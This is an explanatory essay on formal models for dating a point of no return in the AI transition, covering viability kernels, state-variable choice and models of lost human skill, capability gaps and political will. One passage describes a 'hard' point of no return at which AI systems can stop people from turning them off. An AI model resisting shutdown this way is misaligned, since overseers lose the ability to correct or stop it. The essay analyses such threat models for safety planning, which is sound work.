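# Choosing the state space and target set in formal models of the AI transition

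## How a formal model defines a point of no return

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems go from tools under people's direction to systems that can do most of what people do, including research and government. A formal model of this transition represents the world with a few numbers, a rule for how they change, and a list of actions people can take to influence them. To find when it becomes too late to act, the modeller marks some conditions as acceptable, then works out which conditions would still let people keep things acceptable if they did everything right. The point of no return is the edge of this second set of conditions.

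The edge's location depends partly on AI and partly on the modeller's choices about what the numbers stand for and which conditions count as acceptable. Ecologists, climate scientists and roboticists have used the same mathematics for years, and their cases show most clearly how it works.

### The parts of a model

A state variable is a quantity the model tracks over time, such as AI capability or the capacity of institutions to supervise AI. The state, x for short, is the list of all their values at one moment. The state space X contains every combination of values the state variables can take. A control u is an action available to the people whose options the model studies (a government, say, or a group of AI companies), and U is the set of all such actions. The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state from the present state and the action:

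x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

One step may be a month or a year. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) uses this form for a fishery, with fish stocks as the state and fishing effort as the control. Continuous-time models replace the step with a differential equation, and the same definitions apply. When nobody takes special action, the system follows its default path.

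The safe set K holds the states that count as acceptable while the system is in them. The horizon T is how long the system has to stay there: a fixed number of steps, or forever. An acceptable state can have nothing but unacceptable ones ahead of it, so membership of K is not enough. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system in the safe set for the whole horizon. With no end date:

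Viab(K) = { x(0) ∈ K : some u(0), u(1), u(2), … in U keep x(t) in K for every t ≥ 0 }

Viab(K, T) is the version for a fixed horizon, where the condition need only hold up to t = T. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory, the study of such sets, from 1976 onwards for systems that must stay within limits.

A state belongs to the kernel if some course of action works from it, even if people do not find that course, agree on it or carry it out. The kernel is therefore a generous standard, and even perfect management would fail from a state outside it.

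Staying somewhere is one kind of task and getting somewhere is another. For the latter, Aubin, in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, defines the capture basin. Let C be the target set, the states the transition is supposed to reach. The capture basin is the set of states from which some course of action reaches C in finite time, without leaving the safe set on the way:

Capt(C, K) = { x(0) : some actions in U bring x(s) into C at a finite time s, with x(t) in K for every t < s }

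A modeller can also leave out the safe set, which is the same as letting K be the whole state space. A route that passes through a disaster but still reaches the target then counts as a success.

A state can be in the kernel but outside the capture basin. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a walking robot that has not fallen over but has obstacles blocking the way to its destination. It can stay upright forever, so it is in the kernel, but it can never reach its destination, so it is outside the capture basin. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which every state in the capture basin is also in the kernel. This holds if the target lies inside the safe set and people can remain in the target forever once they reach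 it, because they can then travel there safely and stay. If they cannot remain in the target, being able to reach it does not establish that a state is in the kernel.

The point of no return is the boundary of whichever of these two sets the modeller uses. On a given path, usually the default one, it is the last moment when the state is still in the set, and so the last moment when action can succeed.

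### A system with five states

Heim and colleagues explain the kernel with a toy model of a spaceship hovering above the ground, in which gravity is stronger at lower altitudes. A simplified version has five states, and state 5 is the crash.

| Present state | Where the available actions lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 |

In states 1, 2 and 3 the pilot can stay put. From state 4 every action leads to state 5, the crash, and no action leads out of 5. The safe set is every state except 5, K = {1, 2, 3, 4}. On the default path the ship starts in state 1 in year 0 and sinks by one state a year.

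To find the kernel, we list every state in the safe set and cross out states in rounds. In each round, we cross out every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.

In round one, states 1, 2 and 3 stay on the list because each has an action that keeps the system in the same state. The procedure removes state 4 because it leads only to state 5, which is not on the list. Round two removes nothing, since the three remaining states still have those actions, so the procedure stops. The kernel is {1, 2, 3}.

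A ship in state 4 has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that because of states like this, the obvious rule of avoiding failure at the next step works only until the system reaches a state where no action satisfies it. Once a system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time, whatever anyone does. On the default path, the ship is in state 3 in year 2, is in state 4 in year 3, and crashes in year 4. The last year in which the pilot can save it is year 2, even though the ship is still in the safe set in year 3.

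Even in year 2 the pilot has little room for error. Heim and colleagues score each state by the number of actions that keep the system in the kernel. In this example, state 2 scores three and state 3 scores one, so a single mistake in state 3 is fatal even though both states are in the kernel.

In symbols, the crossing-out procedure is

V₀ = K, and Vₖ₊₁ = { x ∈ Vₖ : f(x, u) ∈ Vₖ for some u ∈ U }

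Ocaña Anaya and colleagues explain why the procedure can stop when a round removes nothing. No round removes a kernel state, because every kernel state has an action that leads to a state in the kernel. If a round removes nothing, every state still on the list has an action that leads to a state on the list. People can keep taking such actions forever, so every state on the list is in the kernel. With finitely many states, the procedure must end, since each round except the last removes at least one state. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the same trimming to pairs of a state and an action, which yields the safe actions as well as the kernel. In state 3, the trimming keeps the pair with "hold still" and removes the pair with "sink".

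Each intermediate list Vₖ is also the kernel for a finite horizon, containing the states from which people can stay safe for k steps. States are only ever removed from the list, so a longer horizon never enlarges the kernel. A one-step horizon is enough to rule out state 4. But if state 4 were replaced by a chain of ten states, each leading only to the next and the last only to the crash, a five-step horizon would count the first five as safe, even though the crash is unavoidable from all ten.

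With continuous state variables, the list can keep shrinking indefinitely, though algebra can sometimes show that it stops. The fishery model of Ocaña Anaya and colleagues has two species, each with a minimum stock and a minimum catch, and growth that falls as fishing effort rises. If both stocks, at their minimum levels, would not shrink under the minimum catch, the crossing-out ends after one round. The kernel then consists of the stocks that would still be above the minimum one step after the minimum catch. Without such a shortcut, modellers usually lay a grid over the state space and run an algorithm by the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre, which introduces errors.

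### Changing one thing at a time

The spaceship example is simple enough to show how each modelling choice changes the date. Every row of the next table uses the same default path.

| Model | States from which action can succeed | Last year in which action can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| Safe set {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| Safe set {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| Safe set {1, 2, 3, 4}, new action from 4 back to 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3 |
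| Safe set {1, 2, 3, 4}, target set {1} | {1, 2} | 1 |

Removing state 4 from the safe set K doesn't change the kernel, Viab(K), because state 4 was already outside it. More generally, the kernel stays the same if a modeller trims K to a set K′ that still contains all of Viab(K). A path that stays in K forever passes only through states from which staying in K is possible. Those states make up the kernel, so the path also stays in K′. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a borderline state outside the kernel is acceptable and still compute the same point of no return. Removing state 3, which was in the kernel, moves the point of no return from year 2 to year 1.

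The new action from state 4 back to state 3 means that a ship in state 4 can still be saved, which adds a year to the time available to act. It doesn't help someone who wants to return to state 1, because the ship still cannot climb out of state 3. For that person, the last year in which acting can help is year 1, with or without the new action. A badly chosen target can also make the result meaningless. If the target set is {4}, the capture basin is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and a ship about to crash counts as having reached the target.

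Three rules lie behind these changes, and each has a short proof.

Shrinking the safe set never enlarges the kernel. If K′ ⊆ K, then from any state in Viab(K′) some course of action keeps the system in K′, and therefore in K, so that state is also in Viab(K).

Adding actions never shrinks the kernel. If U ⊆ U′, any course of action that keeps the system in K using U is also available under U′, so every viable state remains viable. This proof assumes that the old actions still have the same effects. If the mere existence of an emergency power changes how companies or rival countries behave, adding it to the model changes the dynamics as well as the set of actions, and the result no longer applies.

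The kernel of two safe sets combined never extends beyond the overlap of their separate kernels, and it can be smaller:

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂)

The inclusion follows from the rule on smaller safe sets, since K₁ ∩ K₂ is contained in both K₁ and K₂. It can be strict, as an example with three states shows. From a, one action leads to b and the other to c, and the system cannot stay at a. Once it reaches b or c, it stays there forever. Let K₁ = {a, b} and K₂ = {a, c}. Each set is its own kernel, because from a the system can move to b and stay in K₁, or move to c and stay in K₂. The two kernels overlap in {a}. The combined safe set K₁ ∩ K₂ is also {a}, but its kernel is empty because both actions leave it.

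In an AI version of the example, an emergency authority in state b keeps people able to correct AI systems but displaces elected government, while in state c elected government continues but can no longer correct the systems. If both requirements must hold together, state a is already past the point of no return, even though it passes when each requirement is tested separately.

### What the modeller has to decide

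Before computing any date, the modeller has to choose the state variables, the dynamics and their default path, the actions and who can take them, the safe set, any target set, the horizon, and how to treat chance. A published case from climate science shows how much the date depends on several of these choices. In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) take an emissions scenario as the default path, a family of reductions as the controls and a temperature limit as the edge of the safe set. Their point of no return is the first year in which even the steepest allowed reduction comes too late, so the last year in which action can succeed is the year before.

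In a simple version of their model, under a middling scenario, they require a 90 per cent probability of staying within the limit and tolerate 20 years outside it. The point of no return is then 2088. With no tolerance it is 2071, and with 50 years it is 2116. If they keep the 20 years but ask for 80 per cent probability the date becomes 2127, and for 99 per cent it becomes 2058. The physics is the same in all five cases. (A tolerance fits the definition of a safe set if the model carries one more state variable, a count of the years spent outside the limit.)

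The choice of controls matters as much. In a more detailed climate model, van Zalinge and colleagues find points of no return around 2050 for staying within two degrees of warming in 2100 if people can set the concentration of greenhouse gases directly. If people can set only emissions, and concentrations follow with a delay, the dates fall in the 2020s. The same problem arises in a model of the AI transition wherever a law or treaty takes years to change what developers do. A modeller who treats the outcome as directly controllable will get a date that is too late. Adding new options delays the date, as the rule on actions requires. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) finds that large-scale removal of carbon dioxide late in the century delays the point of no return for the two-degree target from 2035 to 2042.

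The point of no return also depends on whose actions the model includes. Governments acting together have every option that one of them has alone, plus others. A model of a single government therefore cannot give a later point of no return than an otherwise identical model of the whole group. The default path needs similar care. Kittel and colleagues compute the kernel twice, first with only the default control and then with all controls. States in the smaller kernel are safe if nobody does anything, and the other states in the larger kernel are safe only while somebody keeps managing them. In the spaceship example, the smaller kernel is empty, so no state is safe without management.

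The task itself must be stated precisely. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard tasks for a fixed deadline: being in a set at the deadline, reaching a set by then, staying in a set until then, and two that combine staying with one of the first two. It shows that none of the five covers all the others. Its safe and target sets can also change over time, which suits a transition in which the acceptable level of human oversight might differ from year to year.

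Hirsch and colleagues handle uncertainty by assuming that an opponent picks the worst possible disturbances. Giving the opponent more moves can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it. If a gust can turn "hold still" in state 3 into a slip to state 4, then round one removes state 4, round two removes state 3, and the kernel is {1, 2}. Other authors use probabilities. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the kernel contains only the states from which failure can be avoided with probability one, while van Zalinge and colleagues accept any probability above a threshold.

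The threshold and the horizon therefore have to be chosen together. Suppose that even under the best policy, the hazard (the chance of a catastrophe each year, given that none has happened yet) stays at 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, over ten years, about 37 per cent over a century, and zero over an infinite horizon. If a modeller requires 90 per cent safety forever, the kernel is empty and the point of no return has already passed, unless the model includes a way to drive the hazard towards zero.

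## Choosing the state variables

The spaceship model needed only one state variable, altitude, because altitude determined everything that could happen to the ship next. The AI transition has no obvious single variable like this. A modeller could track the capability of AI systems, the computing power behind them, the skills of the people who supervise them, public opinion, the progress of a rival country and much else. Each extra variable needs an equation, data and computing time, but leaving out an important one can make the model misplace the point of no return by years, or fail to show one at all.

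### Same values, same future

A list of state variables is good enough when any two situations with the same values offer the same options and the same futures. More exactly, the two situations must agree on:

- whether they are acceptable, so that both are in the safe set or both are outside it;
- which actions people can take;
- which values each action leads to one step later (or, if chance plays a part, with what probabilities).

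If the list passes, the crossing-out procedure works on the variables alone. Two situations with the same values either both start in the safe set or both start outside it, and in every round the same actions lead from both to the same next values. The procedure therefore keeps both or removes both. If the list fails, the model may assign the same values to a situation that people can still save and one that they can't, in which case no boundary drawn in terms of those variables will be right.

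Control theorists use almost the same test for decision-makers who see only part of the situation. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a summary of the past counts as an "information state" if it is enough to evaluate performance and to predict its own next value. The second condition is easy to forget. You can tell whether a car has hit a wall from the distance between them, but to predict whether it will, you also need its speed. Similarly, a model may need to include the pace of AI progress as a state variable if developers cannot change it at once.

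The complete history so far always passes the test. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) makes this point about decision problems in general, and adds that a shorter summary need not be unique or as short as possible. The test can therefore rule out some lists of variables, but two modellers can use different lists and both be right.

### Why the capability gap fails the test

A natural first idea is to track one number, the distance between what AI systems can do and what people can keep under control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as

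G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the capabilities of AI systems that matter for the world. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki use the gap between the two to organise questions, and say explicitly that it is not a complete risk model. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and they note that even a constant gap may already be unsafe.

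Even if the measurement problem were solved, the gap between capability and control capacity would fail as a state variable, because its current value doesn't determine how it can change. Suppose capability grows by 50 per cent a year and control capacity by at most 1 point a year. A world with capability 2 and control capacity 1 has a gap of 1, and so does a world with capability 10 and control capacity 9. If control capacity grows by the full point in both, a year later the first world is at 3 and 2, still with a gap of 1, while the second is at 15 and 10, with a gap of 5.

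To see what this does to a point of no return, let the safe set contain every state with a gap of at most 2. People have one action, which is to order a pause in capability growth, and a pause takes a year to come into force. Control capacity keeps growing throughout. Write A for capability and R for control capacity. Whatever people do, capability grows for one more year, so they need

1.5A − (R + 1) ≤ 2, which is the same as G ≤ 3 − A/2

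If this holds and they order the pause now, the gap can only shrink after next year. So before anyone orders a pause, the kernel consists of the states where G is at most 2 and at most 3 − A/2. The second limit tightens as capability rises. At A = 2 it allows a gap of 2, but at A = 10 it requires control capacity to exceed capability by at least 2 points.

| Year | Capability | Control capacity | Gap | Largest gap from which a pause still works |
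|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4 | 2.75 | −0.375 |

On this default path, year 1 is the last year in which a pause can work. A modeller who tracked only the gap would see it stay at 1 from year 0 to year 1, and could easily conclude that there was no deadline.

The delay adds another state variable, whether anyone has already ordered a pause. Two worlds can both be at 4.5 and 3 in year 2, but if people in only one of them ordered a pause the year before, that world is safe forever and the other can no longer be saved.

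The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) has the same feature. In it, two countries both pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The capability gap between them stays constant, but after two years the time the follower would need to catch up by breaking the agreement has fallen from 12 months to under 6.

The gap between capability and control capacity could serve as the only state variable if both grew by a fixed number of points a year, because today's gap would then determine next year's. If both grew by fixed percentages and the safe set were a limit on their ratio, the ratio could serve instead. The right variable depends on the dynamics, so a modeller can't choose it before specifying them.

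The choice of state variables also depends on the outcome the modeller wants to avoid. Sienicki and Sienicki list further factors, such as a system's autonomy, its access to outside tools, its ability to persist, and competitive pressure on developers, and choose different ones for each route to catastrophe. Their short list for deliberate misuse leaves out autonomy because a system can greatly increase a malicious user's capacity for harm without doing much on its own. They add that a factor left off a short list may still be relevant.

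### When a constant has to become a variable

A modeller can also go wrong by holding still something that moves. A two-equation model of lost human skill shows how much can depend on this. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track human capability H, the fraction of full competence that people retain, and delegation D, the fraction of tasks they hand to AI. AI capability K is a constant. The equations are

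dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first term of the first equation is learning. People learn at rate α, only on the tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already know something. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them start again from nothing. The second term is forgetting, at rate β, which grows with delegation. In the second equation people delegate more when AI is better than they are, with sensitivity γ, and when others delegate, with strength δ. (The version here assumes that everyone delegates the same share.)

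Two resting points matter most. At H = 1, D = 0, people keep all their skills and delegate nothing. Small disturbances there grow or decay at the rates −α(1 + ε) and γ(K − 1). Both rates are negative when K is below 1, so the point is then stable. At H = 0, D = 1, people have lost the skill and delegate everything. The rates there are −β and −(γK + δ), so this point is stable for any K. The point H = 0, D = 0 is a resting point only if ε is zero, in which case it is unstable.

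A saddle lies between the two stable outcomes. It is a resting point on the line dividing starting points that lead back to full skill from those that lead to full dependence. Solving the equations with the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) puts the saddle near H = 0.77, D = 0.27 when K = 0.5, near H = 0.94, D = 0.09 when K = 0.85, and near H = 0.98, D = 0.03 when K = 0.95. At K = 1 it merges with the state of full skill, which then stops being stable.

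Now let K grow. A society with nearly full skill and 2 per cent delegation is safe without any intervention if K stays at 0.85 forever. If K rises past 1, the same society drifts into full dependence unless somebody holds delegation down. So two situations with equal H and D can have opposite futures, and K has to join the state. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation themselves. They expect that a growing K would turn the fixed threshold into a moving one and probably speed up the slide into dependence. (Their way of scoring K from benchmarks caps it at 1, so measurements on that scale could never show that K had gone past it.)

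If K follows a schedule that nobody can influence, the date determines K, so the model can use the date in place of K. But if governments can slow AI progress, K can differ between two worlds on the same date, so it needs its own equation.

A quantity can be treated as constant if it barely changes in the time the rest of the system takes to settle. At K = 0.85, a small rise in delegation fades over roughly 13 time units, because 1/(0.5 × 0.15) is about 13. At K = 0.95, it takes about 40. The approximation gets worse as K approaches 1 because the system takes longer to settle.

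It would also be a mistake to keep only K, because whether a level of AI capability is a point of no return for a society depends on how skilled and how dependent its people already are. Park and colleagues report a critical value of K near 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply in a simulated population of 100 people that starts at about H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. From this starting point, the two equations lead to full dependence at K = 0.85, even though full skill is stable at the same K. Delegation can fall only if H exceeds 0.85 + D, which is 0.95 at the start. With a tenth of tasks delegated, H cannot rise above about 0.93, so delegation keeps growing.

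### Can lost skill come back?

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as almost irreversible. They put the recovery time at about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε = 0.01. With α = 0.05 this is 2,000 time units, and they state that H takes about that long to rise from 0 to 0.5 even with all AI removed.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation held at zero, the forgetting term disappears and dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). The time from H = 0 to H = 0.5 is then

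T = ∫₀^0.5 dH / [α(H + ε)(1 − H)]

= [ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01/1)] / (1.01α)

≈ 4.6/α

This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about 92 time units when α = 0.05, less than a twentieth of 2,000. The longer figure comes from assuming that the speed of learning stays at αε, its value at H = 0. In the equation, people learn faster as they regain skill, so H + ε at first doubles about every 14 time units. Recovery time therefore grows only slowly as ε shrinks. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/(αε) by a hundred but only doubles the true recovery time, to about 9.2/α.

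A sensitivity analysis in the paper agrees with the shorter time. Park and colleagues report 77.8 time units for ε = 0.01, and the integral gives almost exactly that if H starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

The recovery time, 4.6/α, depends on the learning rate α, for which there is little evidence. In fitting the model to studies of students, doctors, navigation and pilots, Park and colleagues set α to 1 and estimate how fast people forget. If the time unit is a week, as it is for the doctors, recovery to half of full skill takes under five weeks. Their fit to PISA, the international school tests, gives α = 0.013 (95 per cent range 0.008 to 0.038). If the time unit there is a year, recovery takes about 350 years (range 120 to 570). That fit treats internet use as delegation and school mathematics scores as capability, so it is weak evidence about skills lost to AI. Recovery could therefore still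 take centuries, but the cause would be a low learning rate, not the near-zero starting point.

All of these times assume that people keep delegation at zero throughout. If they cut it only once, it grows back for as long as K exceeds H. Near H = 0, with K at 0.85, a small amount of delegation grows at a rate of at least 0.42 per time unit, much faster than skill, which grows at 0.05. To prevent this regrowth, people would have to keep delegation at zero until H passed K, which takes about 6.3/α, or 126 time units at α = 0.05. If K is 1 or more, H can never pass it, so they would have to keep delegation at zero indefinitely.

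In this model, full dependence is permanent if delegation always follows the second equation, but every state is recoverable if people can force delegation down and keep it down.

The treatment of AI use matters just as much in a simpler model. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has one state variable, human adaptive capacity, and treats the intensity of AI use as exogenous. When that intensity is below a critical value, the model has a minimum viable capacity. If a society's capacity falls below this minimum, it declines towards zero even though a healthy steady state still exists. But the minimum is defined for a fixed level of AI use. To find out whether such a society could still recover, a modeller would have to specify how far people could reduce that level and then compute the kernel.

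### What an average hides

H in the two-equation model is an average over a population, and averages can fail the test too. The average is 0.5 both in a society where everyone has half of full skill and in one where half the people have full skill and the rest have none. With no delegation, the learning term makes the average grow at 0.255α in the first society and 0.005α in the second, a 51-fold difference.

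Park and colleagues find that the two equations predict 46 to 152 per cent more lost capability than the simulation with separate individuals, because in the simulation some people adopt AI slowly and stay skilled. If a safe set requires only that enough experts remain to check AI systems, the average can give a date that is far too early. The share of people above some level of skill may then be the better variable.

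A model may also need separate variables for different skills. Park and colleagues add a second skill and let people use the time AI saves them on the first to practise it. As long as AI handles only the first skill, total capability can rise modestly. Once AI is good at both, both skills collapse. A single H can't represent the interval in which delegation raises total capability, so a model that tests policies for that interval needs at least two skill variables.

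### Political will

The recovery calculation assumes that people can set delegation to zero. In practice, a government might be unable to get that through parliament, or might not want to. Some writers on AI risk therefore distinguish between a hard and a soft point of no return. At the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could turn them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on these systems.

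A common objection to treating a lack of will to govern as a point of no return is that will fluctuates. Governments that have no interest in restraint today may become interested after a disaster and lose interest again later. The reply is that dependence might become so deep that no independent will to govern is left to recover. A formal model can show when each position is right.

The simplest way to include will is as a fixed limit on the available actions. With the baseline rates above and a safe set of H ≥ 0.5, suppose that people can set delegation anywhere from m, the lowest politically possible share, up to 1. When H = 0.5 and delegation is at m, learning adds 0.01275(1 − m) to H per time unit and forgetting removes 0.015m. The two are equal at m = 0.46. If m is lower, people can stay in the safe set forever from any state in it, so the kernel is the whole safe set. If m is higher,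 H eventually falls below 0.5 from every starting point, so the kernel is empty. This calculation doesn't use AI capability, because K matters only through the second equation, which people override when they set delegation directly. Changing the controls can therefore change which state variables the model needs.

Limits on action may also depend on the state. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, distinguishes political from technical feasibility. It argues that the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life. If dependence alone determined what was politically possible, a modeller could make m rise with D instead of adding a variable.

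But *The Closing Window* also describes forces in the other direction. Job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI, and a regime that still let people use existing systems would be easier to support. Two countries with the same H, D and K could then differ in what their governments could do because one had just been through a disaster. If that difference lasts, political will has to be a state variable with its own equation.

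A small example shows how a model can include both fluctuating will and a point of no return. Suppose dependence rises by one level a year until a government restrains AI, and restraint at level d requires will of at least d. Each year, will is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, independent of earlier years, and the government restrains AI as soon as its will is high enough.

At level 1, the government may still be able to act the year after a year with will 0. It has a two-thirds chance of being able to act in the first year and, if it can't, a one-third chance in the next, which gives 78 per cent in total. At level 2 it has one last chance, of one-third. At level 3 no possible value of will is enough, so fluctuations in will no longer matter. The point of no return is therefore level 3, where dependence exceeds the highest will that can still occur. A modeller who requires a 75 per cent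 chance of success would place it at level 2.

In this example, past values of will don't help predict the future, so dependence is the only state variable the model needs. If a year of low will made another more likely, will would have to be a state variable too.

How a model should treat political will depends on whose will it is. In a model of a government's options, the attitudes of voters, companies and rival states can limit what the government is able to do, but the government's own reluctance is part of the choice under study. Modelling that reluctance as a limit would treat unwillingness as inability, and the model would then show a point of no return that the government could undo by changing its mind. With the same dynamics, safe set and horizon, a soft point of no return, which includes political limits, can never come later than the hard one, which leaves them out, because political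 limits only remove actions. The gap between the two dates measures how much time depends on politics.

### What three models leave out

Another recent model makes human skill and AI capability both state variables, but fixes how much people rely on AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, track human cognition H, the quality of the data available for training Q, and model capability M:

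dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + r_M

Here u is the share of thinking that people hand to AI, and the r terms are outside help such as education, data curation and research. The other letters are positive constants, and α and β are unrelated to the rates in the skill model. People who think for themselves improve the data, good data improves models, and text written by AI degrades both.

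Wu and colleagues describe a loop in which models also affect human cognition, but the first equation does not contain M. People lose skill at a rate that depends only on u, and u does not depend on M, so the rate is the same however good or bad AI is. To close the loop, u would have to rise as models improve, much as delegation does in the skill model.

They also report a critical level of reliance at which a healthy equilibrium loses its stability. The printed equations don't produce one. For a fixed u above zero they are linear and have a single resting point. Small disturbances from it change at the rate −bu and at the two roots λ of

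λ² + fβαuλ + edαu = 0

All the coefficients are positive, so both roots have negative real parts and the resting point is stable for every such u. The resting level of H falls smoothly as u rises, and H recovers steadily if people bring u down. Wu and colleagues present the system as a conceptual framework, not a validated model. It can describe a gradual decline, but a modeller would have to impose a point of no return from outside, for example as a minimum level of H combined with a limit on how fast people can reduce u.

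The third model, from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), describes a company developing frontier AI. It tracks capability and safety knowledge while computing power grows on a schedule.

| Model | State variables | Fixed or set from outside | What it can represent | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Human capability, delegation | AI capability | Two stable outcomes with a dividing line; skill that is slow to relearn | AI progress; safety research; a sudden loss of control |
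| Wu and colleagues | Human cognition, data quality, model capability | Reliance on AI | Gradual decline of skill, data and models | Reliance that grows as AI improves; a tipping point |
| Gan | AI capability, safety knowledge, computing power | The rival, as a deadline | Pauses; safety research; the chance of losing control | Human skill; dependence; changes in public support |

None of the three models can replace the others. A pause that gives safety researchers more time looks good in Gan's model, but the same pause could leave people using existing systems for years and losing skills, which only the first two models could represent. Combining all the variables would cover more, but the modeller would have to supply equations for how they affect one another, and none of these papers provides them.

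Gan's two papers show a more careful way to expand a model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the rival appears only as a deadline for the leader to reach each level of capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the rival's capability a state variable, because the rival learns from the leader and a fixed deadline can't represent how the rival's progress depends on what the leader does.

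### When to stop adding variables

The complete history always passes the test, so a modeller could add variables indefinitely, but the computation required grows quickly. With 20 grid points per variable, three variables give 8,000 states and six give 64 million. Each new equation also adds guesses about rates nobody has measured.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) relaxes the test. It requires only that the chosen variables predict the final cost and their own next values to within set errors, and it derives an upper bound on the resulting loss of performance. A modeller who wants a date needs some caution with such bounds, because a small error in cost can accompany a large error in the kernel. In the example with limits on delegation, moving m from 45 to 47 per cent changes the kernel from the whole safe set to the empty set.

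It is therefore better to check whether a candidate variable changes the last date for action. The modeler computes that date twice, with the variable fixed at the lowest and then the highest value it could plausibly have over the horizon, and everything else unchanged. In the example with the pause, one candidate is the delay before a pause takes effect. The last year for action is year 2 with no delay, year 1 with a one-year delay, and year 0 with a two-year delay. This difference is too large to ignore for a government that plans a year ahead.

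Testing a variable only at fixed extremes can miss harm that comes from its changes over time or from its combination with something else. If people can influence the candidate variable, or if it responds to the state, the modeller should also let it vary in a rough version of the model and repeat the check with other doubtful variables at their extremes. The modeller should also check again when extending the horizon, because small neglected influences add up.

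The modeller can stop adding state variables when no remaining candidate, alone or in a plausible combination, would shift the last date for action enough to change what anyone should do. If a candidate would shift the date that much but nobody knows how it behaves, including it with an invented equation would only hide that uncertainty. It is better to leave the candidate out and report how early and how late it could make the last date for action.

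## Tying the variables to measurements

If the threshold in a model is an AI capability of 0.85, someone has to decide which observation counts as 0.85. Until they do, the threshold can't be dated, and two modellers who agree on every equation can disagree about whether it has already been crossed.

### Four exams and a date in March 2023

In the two-equation model of lost skill, Park and colleagues measure AI capability K with four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems), the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam for American lawyers. They divide an AI system's score on each test by the score of human experts (89.8, 100, 87 and 90 per cent, respectively) and count any ratio above 1 as 1. K is the average of the four ratios.

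| AI system | MMLU | HumanEval | Medical exam | Bar exam | Average K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The threshold in their simulation is about 0.85. GPT-4 is just above it, which puts the crossing in March 2023. (In their model this is a point of no return only if nobody can force delegation back down.)

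GPT-4 exceeds the threshold by only 0.01. Park and colleagues note that a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83, which makes GPT-4o, 14 months later, the first system in the table above the threshold. Counting the programming test twice has the same effect, as does requiring a score above 0.85 on every test, since GPT-4 scores only 0.67 in programming. The threshold is also uncertain, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 when Park and colleagues vary the other rates in their simulation. GPT-4 exceeds the lowest value in that range with either bar exam result, and the highest with neither.

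Small errors in K also affect the predicted outcome after the crossing. Human capability in the simulation settles at 0.59 when K is 0.85, and at 0.16 when K is 0.90. If the scale is off by 0.05, we therefore can't tell whether a society would keep more than half its skill or lose most of it.

### What the cap at 1 hides

GPT-4 already scores 1.00 on the medical exam, so no later system can score higher, however much better it is at medicine. Removing the cap would help only a little, because each exam has a maximum score, and perfect scores on all four would average 1.09.

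When K is above 1, its exact value makes a large difference in the model. If everyone has full skill, small amounts of delegation double about every 14 time units when K is 1.1 and every 1.4 when K is 2. The cap removes this difference by setting K to 1 for both societies.

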